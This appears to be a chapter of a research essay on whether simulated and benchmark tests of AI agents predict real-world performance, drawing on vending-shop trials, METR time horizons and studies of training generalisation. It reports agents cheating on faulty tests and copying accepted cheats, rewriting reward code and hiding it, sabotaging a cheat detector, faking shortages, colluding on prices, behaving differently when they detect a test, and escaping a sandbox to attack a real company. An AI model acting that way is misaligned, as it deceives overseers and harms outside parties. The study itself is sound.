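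Vending-Bench 2 drew on experience with real vending machines. Its additions include suppliers who act against the agent's interests, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over the benchmark's simulated year. Chen and colleagues note that after the model found good products and suppliers, its balance grew fairly steadily.

Agents have had a harder time running real shops, largely because of the customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly to see how Vending-Bench would carry over to the physical world. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers, but employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which led to more requests for metal cubes, and Claudius sold them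 at a loss. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from a nearby fridge. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

The shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models, better software and a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Newer models are thus better at ordinary buying and selling in both simulations and real shops. Results from the two settings match less closely on how an agent copes with people who want to take advantage of it.

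Employees kept finding new ways to lead Claudius into mistakes. One persuaded it, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee had been elected to the job. Another proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its AI boss were both ready to agree until somebody told them about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures. A simulation would have revealed that mistake only if someone had coded the law into it.

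The AI boss was supposed to make the shop more disciplined, and discounts did fall by about 80%. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents using the same underlying model and sharing its weaknesses. A customer who can fool one agent has a good chance of fooling the other.

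Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to outwit the system. According to Futurism, the agent in the newspaper's office started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Neither group was typical of customers, since the reporters were testing the system and Anthropic's employees were often playing with it. Most shoppers would put less effort into outwitting the system, but a fraudster who could make a living from it might be more persistent than either group.

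These experiments are small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. The shops and the simulations also differed in their models, tools and products, so we cannot calculate from them how well a simulated score predicts a real profit.

The company's larger projects have had some of the same problems. Andon Market, the San Francisco shop described earlier, opened in April 2026. Shortly afterward, its agent Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely, and the shop's later losses proved them right. KTVU also reported that Luna had made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The excess stock included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store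 and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

People can also make an agent's plan go better. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of another Andon Labs project, a café with an AI agent named Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff objected, she suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. A simulation without helpful employees might underestimate how well an agent will do in a real café.

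Competing agents can also respond to a plan by making deals and breaking them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of Vending-Bench in which three models ran rival machines and could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An agent tested alone has no competitors to make such deals with. The final balances could also mislead a real shop owner, because an agreement between competitors to keep prices up is usually illegal.

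### Agents in the company of other agents

An agent's own behavior may change when it works alongside other agents. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, built a simulated town where ten agents could talk, trade, vote on new rules and commit crimes for 15 days. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. Four towns each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models:

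| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crime | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with some disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Frequent violence and arson | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then leveled off | The most active, but closely divided |

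Some agents behaved differently in the mixed town than agents running the same model did in a town of their own. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but three of their 8,168 actions in the mixed town were crimes. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and argue that an agent's safety depends partly on its neighbors.

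Three crimes are too few to establish a change for Claude. The drop for Grok is much larger, but it comes from three agents, and the two rates cover different periods because the Grok town lasted only four days. Gemini agents broke the rules often in both towns, which suggests that the choice of model still mattered a lot. The researchers ran each setup several times and saw the same broad patterns, but the figures come from one run per town. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

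Some behavior took many days to develop. On day 12, a Claude agent in the mixed town published a statistical study of its neighbors' aggression. It cited earlier papers by agents in the town, including one by the other Claude agent, and made four predictions to check later. But the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues think early records might predict how a long run will end. That would make short tests more useful, but the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing how five towns turned out. A better way to check the idea would be to predict in advance how new towns will turn out.

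Counting crimes also missed some bad behavior. The all-Claude town had no crimes, but it had 18 confirmed cases of deception, the most of any town. Typically, an agent told others it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent it some, but the town's accounts showed it still had credits.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of other agents more carefully, in 17 experiments with designs fixed in advance. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing what was wanted. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Vaid told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong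 answer needed to pass.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose ten agents share such a file, and each has a 4% chance of cheating in the first round. There is about a 34% chance that at least one will cheat. If the agents didn't influence each other, we would expect 0.4 cheats in the second round as well. If an accepted cheat in the file raises every agent's chance to 94%, we would expect about 3.4. The product baseline, which multiplies the success rates of separate stages, would leave out this increase if it relied on tests of agents working alone.

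Models differed greatly in how they responded to accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But no single ranking of models is likely to hold everywhere. Vaid notes that in another study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. That study also tested five open models that shared a memory with a cheating agent, and their cheating rates ranged from zero to about 6%. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is honest, because a weak model may try to cheat and fail.

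The cheats probably spread because agents saw a method that worked and took the word "accepted" as a sign that it was allowed. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, so rejecting cheats does not fully solve the problem if other agents can still read them.

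Honest agents' warnings helped most when they came early. A warning in the team's chat reduced cheating to 20% if the file did not show that the system had accepted the cheat. If the file did show this, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning.

The cheating sometimes carried over to a second problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. The file for the second problem was empty for both groups. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

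A company cannot safely assume that an agent that behaves well alone will behave well in a team. But short tests can measure some of this influence, because most of Vaid's experiments were short episodes. Vaid usually gave an agent a file that already contained a cheat instead of running a whole team. Cheating sometimes increased even without such a file. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that were not told this and saw an empty file. Before the agent in the software business joins a team, its overseers could run the billing task again with a colleague's dishonest fix in the project's history, marked as approved. They would still have to guess which bad examples its future colleagues will set.

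## Sandbox results compared with results in real use

Few companies have let an agent run a whole business, so there is little direct evidence of how well a score in a simulated market predicts real profit. There is much more evidence from software development and AI research, because agents do this work every day and organizations such as METR test them on similar sandboxed tasks.

### How METR fits a time horizon

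The tasks in METR's original set took skilled people from one second to about 30 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-minute task of fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. It also describes an eight-hour task of speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, with a target of 30 times its original speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. Many people did not finish, and in one part of the data only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

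METR has an agent attempt each task six times and reviews runs that look like cheating. It then fits the log-logistic curve, which has this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1.

A model's time horizon can improve at a 50% success rate without improving at 80%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

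An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer can't tell from the horizon which group the next task belongs to.

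Long tasks are also scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours on this set were unreliable.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's researchers have listed several systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph* as evidence that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the work can be. No task involves other agents, such as the competitors and customers who can upset a business plan. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The billing fix from the software business would be similar to these tasks, but running the business would be different because the agent has a limited budget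 and cannot take back an email that quotes the wrong price to every customer.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the differences between sandbox tasks and real use matter. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, but performance improved over time at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Automatic scoring can also overstate success, since the maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

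Another difference is that METR times people who are new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results on these tasks were consistent with their measured horizons when METR used the contractors' times. A task that METR rates at eight hours may therefore take an experienced employee an hour or less.

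### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's measurements to longer, more open-ended tasks. They found that 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is growth of roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025.

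Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of seven months and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. At the new pace, it would reach that length around September 2027 and 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, around June 2028. These horizons would still be for self-contained tasks and measured against people new to the work.

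Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion seems too strong. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong by that factor, but their growth rate would not change. At the present pace, even a tenfold error would change the date when AI reaches any given horizon by only about a year.

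Models did less well on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can't easily check such work automatically during training. METR did see improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so the weakness may not last. For now, it affects the decisions that matter most to the software business, such as which product to build.

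Some users have noticed a similar unevenness. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's summary of early reactions, but a benchmark with precise instructions would tend to miss the fault he describes.

Closed tasks can also make agents look worse than they are. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an early 2026 essay by a METR employee, reports that agents had recently done better on very long jobs than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest. The author guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could be measured. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set of tasks, so it does not show whether that guess was right.

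### What OpenAI's agents do at work

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported how often agents completed tasks for the company's research staff. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon should do much better than that. If β is 1, METR's curve predicts that it will complete about 90% of three-hour tasks and 82% of six-hour tasks.

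The type of work mattered a great deal. The table combines OpenAI's three main examples with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data:

| Type of work | Tasks the agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
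| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The best and worst types of work are 54 percentage points apart, while the two task lengths are only 11 apart. Some types of work probably involve longer tasks than others, which would explain part of the 54-point gap. Even so, an overseer who knows only how long a job would take a person is missing much of what determines whether an agent can do it.

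These figures are harder to verify than a benchmark score, because real requests rarely come with a test suite. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report also needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

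An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to somebody who checks its work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a survey of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 of whom would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes.

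Anthropic has released less detail. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at nearly twice their earlier pace. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the company's index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate real improvement. Staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

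### Are real horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside AI companies show far shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do. By these estimates, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

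Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from METR's data and the models' scores on a general index of ability. The predictions are about six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than would be expected from the benchmarks.

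The gap looks smaller at the 50% threshold. We can check this roughly by treating OpenAI's two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting METR's type of curve to their success rates:

| Rough horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

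Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks much shorter than those in either group, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But they suggest that Naam and METR could both be right about growth. At 50%, the internal horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80%, it barely grew, because the October curve falls more gradually as tasks get longer. METR's 27-hour horizon is about 11 times the internal 50% horizon, whereas Naam found a 33-fold gap at 80%.

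High thresholds are also very sensitive to bad tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. When β is 1, these requests cut the measured 80% horizon by three-quarters but the 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam tries to correct for this and reports that uncertainty in the correction does not change the overall conclusions much.

A second reply is that the two sets of figures may be based on different people's working times. METR times newcomers, but a company may estimate how long a task would take its own experienced staff. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as contractors did compared with maintainers, a task that takes an insider 2 hours 20 minutes would take a newcomer about 12 to 42 hours. METR's 27 hours falls within that range, so this difference could explain the whole gap at 50%.

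Expert timing probably can't explain the whole gap at 80%. A task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and about five hours, still less than the predicted nine hours. Naam accepts that expert timing could account for up to a tenfold gap but points out that the gaps at 80% are larger. The reply also depends on OpenAI having estimated insiders' times, but the September report describes its task lengths only as the estimated time a human would take.

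Finally, researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. An agent might complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If difficult tasks grow from a fifth of its work to three-fifths, its overall success rate will fall from 52% to 36% although the agent is as good as before. Success rates can also rise without the agent improving, and OpenAI warned that part of its reported improvement might come from changes in what staff delegated. This makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from a few months' growth at one company, whether fast or slow. Giving old and new agents the same sample of real requests would show much more clearly how fast they were improving.

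For a long plan, the right threshold depends on how much checking people will do. If someone reviews every result and discards the bad ones, a 50% success rate may be good enough. If ten stages must all succeed without review, the agent needs to pass each one about 93% of the time to have an even chance of completing the plan. Naam's choice of 80% is closer to that rate but still too low.

### More code, but few extra releases

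An agent can succeed at real tasks without bringing a business much closer to its goals. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have made releases larger or better, and some may have gone into projects that were never released, or waited for people to test it and decide what to do with it. The figures don't separate these explanations, but they show that we can't use the increase in code to estimate how many more products people will release.

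The agent in the software business could easily follow the same pattern. It might complete twice as many coding tasks as a human team, and every one might pass a careful review. That would help little if customers did not want the new features, or if every release needed approval from one person who was already overworked.

### When a model recognizes a test

The problems described so far could make a sandbox misleading even if an agent behaved the same way inside and outside it. But an agent may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. For example, it might follow a spending limit in a sandbox because it thinks somebody is grading it, then ignore the limit when handling a real budget.

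An agent that can usually recognize tests could fail much more often in real use than in the sandbox. Suppose it exceeds its budget in 10% of the jobs it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it will overspend in 1% of them. If it also mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests, it will overspend in 9% of real jobs, nine times the rate in tests. Normally, 300 test episodes without overspending would be evidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%, but with this agent they would be consistent with a rate of about 9% in real use. If the agent recognized every test, it would never overspend in one, so no number of test episodes would reveal the problem.

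Developers report signs of evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the testing organization Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehavior in an early version. But Apollo did not consider its results much evidence either way, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and that the two scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. If the newer model recognizes more of those tests, an equal score is weaker evidence that it will behave equally well in use.

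Signs that a model recognized a test do not prove that the result is wrong, because the model may have behaved no differently. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment on whether this recognition affects behavior. Anthropic weakened patterns inside the model that were associated with recognizing a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that awareness of being tested had made some of the results look better. The experiment does not show how the model would behave in a real job, because altering a model internally can have other effects.

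Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also underestimate how often it recognizes a test, since it may do so without saying so. Records of real work, such as OpenAI's data from its own research, avoid much of this problem, but nobody can repeat the same job under identical conditions, and the grading is less certain.

Evaluation awareness can make an agent either more or less careful. An agent that believes its customers are imaginary may take risks that it would not take with real ones. It may also put effort into the test itself, for example by trying to find out how the grader works.

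### A test with effects outside the sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The incident undermines one of the main reasons for testing agents in a sandbox, which is that they can fail there without harming anyone. That is true only if the sandbox works, and a more capable agent may find weaknesses that the sandbox's designers missed.

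OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Overseers of the simulated advertising campaign would face a much smaller version of the same problem. Before letting the agent email its invented customers, they would need to make sure none of the messages could reach a real address.

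## What a model trained on short episodes does on long ones

Training a model on graded episodes makes high-scoring behavior more likely, but nobody writes down the rule that the model should follow. The model learns a set of habits that earned good scores, and several other sets might have earned them too.

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of short business tasks, then puts it in charge of the software business for six months. The table shows four rules that it might have learned and what each would lead it to do:

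| Rule the model might have learned | A billing fix that the grader checks carefully | A pricing page that the grader skims | Month four, when customers start to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the person wants | Fixes the bug | States the cancellation terms clearly | Reports the problem and looks for the cause |
| Do what the grader would rate highly | Fixes the bug | Buries the awkward terms | Presents the figures in a flattering way |
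| Get the best figures within two weeks | Fixes the bug | Buries the terms if that brings in more sign-ups | Offers a discount that the business can't afford for long |
| Behave well while people are checking, to gain something later | Fixes the bug | States the terms clearly | Behaves well unless it sees a good enough opportunity |

All four rules produce the same billing fix, so the developer could grade a thousand more similar tasks as correct and still not know which rule the model had learned. Researchers call the last possibility deceptive alignment.

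When the rules lead to different behavior, the grades may reward the wrong one. Suppose that in 200 of 10,000 training episodes, a model could earn a higher grade by misleading the grader than by doing the job well. A model that aims for high ratings would earn more in those 200 episodes than one that does what the person wants, and the same in the other 9,800. Since no episode gives a higher grade to the model the developer wanted, the grades give no reason to expect training to produce it. Training still might, because that model's rule may be easier to learn or because the model can't yet mislead the grader.

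A model can also have the right aim but lack the skill to pursue it for six months. Most of the evidence is about skill, which is easier to test than aim.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Peter Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions only and tested them on hard ones. They used four sets of questions with known answers, ranging from third-grade science to college-level physics. In a set of school math problems, the easy ones took two or three steps to solve and the hard ones took six to eleven. In some experiments, the "training" was eight or ten examples placed in the model's prompt. In others, the researchers adjusted the model itself.

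They measured how much of the benefit of hard training examples a model could get from easy ones:

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after learning from easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recovered 80% of the gap.

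The models usually recovered between 70% and 100%. This held for models with 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters and for seven measures of difficulty, including grade level, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Easy examples could work better than hard ones, because they cost less to collect and their labels contain fewer mistakes.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge they needed, and that the examples mainly drew it out. If so, short training could help an agent run a business to the extent that it has already learned how to run one from books and websites. But even after recovering 80% of the gap, the model in the invented example still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. The researchers also found that the benefit may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training ones, and running a business for six months is much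 harder than a 20-minute billing fix.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. Given an instruction and two responses, a reward model picks the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 such pairs. A model trained on easy visual puzzles was right 75% of the time on much harder ones. A model trained on Python programming was right 84% of the time on questions about American history.

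Clymer and colleagues concluded that these models tended to favor responses that a typical person online might write, rather than judge whether a response followed instructions. They tested the models on examples in which the response that followed the instruction was not the one that sounded most like ordinary internet text. In some, the instruction mentioned a reward for answering incorrectly, such as $100 or a free personal trainer, and the models often picked the wrong response. The researchers collected the 15 hardest pairs into a benchmark. Even methods that drew on the models' internal workings scored close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15.

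The score of 84% on history questions was therefore consistent with at least two different rules, even though history is very different from Python. The difference showed only in a test designed to separate the rules. A developer could design a similar test for the pricing page by including cases where honest terms would lower the grade.

Both studies used models far weaker than today's. They could measure success only because the researchers already knew the answers to the hard questions, and nobody has such answers for a six-month plan. The questions were hard mainly because they required more education or reasoning. Some of Hase's measures counted length, such as the number of words or steps, but no question took months to resolve, and no competitor could respond to the answer.

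### Training on tasks of increasing length

*h1* (2025) describes a method meant to teach models to handle longer tasks. It joins short problems with known answers into chains, so that later steps depend on earlier ones. A grader then needs to check only the final answer.

Starting with long chains would give a weak model very little to learn from. If it solves each short problem 60% of the time, it will complete a chain of ten only about 0.6% of the time, and nearly all of its attempts will receive no reward. The method therefore starts with short chains and lengthens them in stages. This greatly improved results on the chained problems, and the improvement carried over to harder problems that were not chains.

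*h1* also showed that to succeed on long chains, a model has to learn to use its earlier results in later steps as well as solve single problems accurately. The staged training improved both abilities. This suggests that training can reduce the horizon residual, which is how much worse an agent does on a whole task than its results on the separate stages predict. But the training included long chains as well as short ones, and a computer could check the answer to every chain.

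*AgentGym-RL* (2025) applies a similar staged approach to agents that take many actions in a simulated environment. The agents did well in the kinds of environment they had trained in. The researchers list adapting to new environments and unfamiliar tools as a key remaining challenge, and they describe the tasks in most such studies, including their own, as relatively simple digital ones. Launching a business would involve many unfamiliar tools and a changing environment.

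Developers can also train agents directly on very long tasks. *KLong* (2026) does this with tasks that involve long-running experiments and produce more text than the model can take in at once. As training tasks get longer, it becomes harder to tell how much of the growth in METR's time horizons reflects skills carried over from short tasks. For example, an agent that now completes 27-hour tasks may have practiced on 10-hour ones.

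Christiano has suggested several ways a model's skill could carry over to tasks longer than any it trained on. The model could make a short-term prediction, then another starting from the first, and so on. It could also learn to group minutes into hours and hours into days, then apply the same method to weeks and months. Training on a widening range of task lengths might gradually eliminate ways of thinking that work only for short tasks.

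Long plans run into events that short episodes rarely contain. A market crash with a 10% chance of happening each year would occur in about 4 out of 1,000 two-week campaigns, but in about 50 out of 1,000 six-month plans. Even an agent trained on 1,000 realistic two-week campaigns would have had very little practice at surviving a crash, and it would have had none if the simulation's designers had left crashes out. But an agent with six months also has more time to recover from mistakes or hire help.

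Chen and colleagues' simulated software company, which runs for 500 days, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one agent on 50-day runs and another on 500-day runs, then compare both with an untrained agent over 500 days. If the untrained agent finished with $1 million on average, the agent trained on short runs with $2 million, and the agent trained on long runs with $5 million, short training would have produced 25% of the gain from long training. Researchers could also record how often each agent misled its customers, which the cash balance would not show.

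### When a model learns to cheat

In Vaid's experiments, cheating carried over to a second problem mainly within the same conversation, so the agents seem to have been responding to what was already in it. A habit that a model learns in training could last much longer, because training changes the model itself.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on. In an early one, it could earn a higher score by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it a task it had never practiced, where it could rewrite the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.1%), and in 7 of those it also changed the tests to hide what it had done. A model without this training never rewrote the code in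 100,000 attempts. Training on milder kinds of cheating had occasionally led to a more serious kind.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found larger effects in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic where those methods worked. After the model learned to cheat, it also began misbehaving in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

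The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model behaved well in tests that also resembled chats, but continued to misbehave when working as an agent. This is fairly direct evidence that good conduct in one kind of short episode may not extend to other kinds of work, even when that work is also short.

Changing the instructions helped much more. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. What a model carries over from training seems to depend partly on whether it learned to treat the behavior as forbidden. The researchers had taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary training has these effects. They also did not test the model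 on plans that lasted months.

### Would later checks expose the problem?

A company could train an agent on quick grades and then check its work much more carefully after a year. Christiano and another alignment researcher, Richard Ngo, disagreed about how much this check would reveal. Their exchange began with Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, which describes how machine learning could make society better at getting what it can measure while results for everything else slowly worsen.

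Ngo doubted that a model would carry a narrow goal from short tasks to long ones. Reducing reported crime over 10 minutes has little in common with reducing it over a year, so a model trained on the first would not have learned a clear goal for the second. Ngo thought it more likely that a model trained on many different tasks would learn to follow instructions in general. Christiano replied that it could equally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. That rule is just as general, so the differences between short and long tasks are no reason to expect one over the other.

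Ngo also distinguished the measurements developers use in training, which take little time and effort, from the more demanding ones they can use to judge a finished system. A model that has never trained on the more demanding measurements has had no practice at gaming them. If it learned only to look good after a week, it would probably look bad after a year, and the developers would find out.

Christiano was more worried about a model that learned to look good whenever anyone checked:

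| What the model aims for | Grade after a week | Review after a year | What its overseers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good grade after a week | Good | Probably poor | Probably poor |
| A good grade whenever anyone checks | Good | Good | Poor wherever nobody checks |
| What its overseers want | Good | Good | Good |

The review after a year would expose a model that aims only for the weekly grade. It would not distinguish between the other two models, so developers could not use it to learn which training methods produce the model they want.

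Ngo replied that passing a very different check is still good evidence. The more the yearly review differs from the weekly grade, the fewer bad aims would lead a model to do well on both. Society could also examine widely used models far more thoroughly than any training episode, perhaps with thousands of people working on it full-time. Another participant estimated that developers could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on each of these later checks as on a training grade.

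But developers will also use the later checks to choose their training methods. If a model fails its yearly review, they will change something and try again, and they may end up with a model that is good at passing reviews. Ngo thought this pressure would be weak because it is so slow. In five years, a developer could learn from about 260 weekly reviews in a row, but only five yearly ones. Christiano thought a small amount of data might be enough, because a model could learn from it to predict the later reviews, and developers could then train other models on those predictions.

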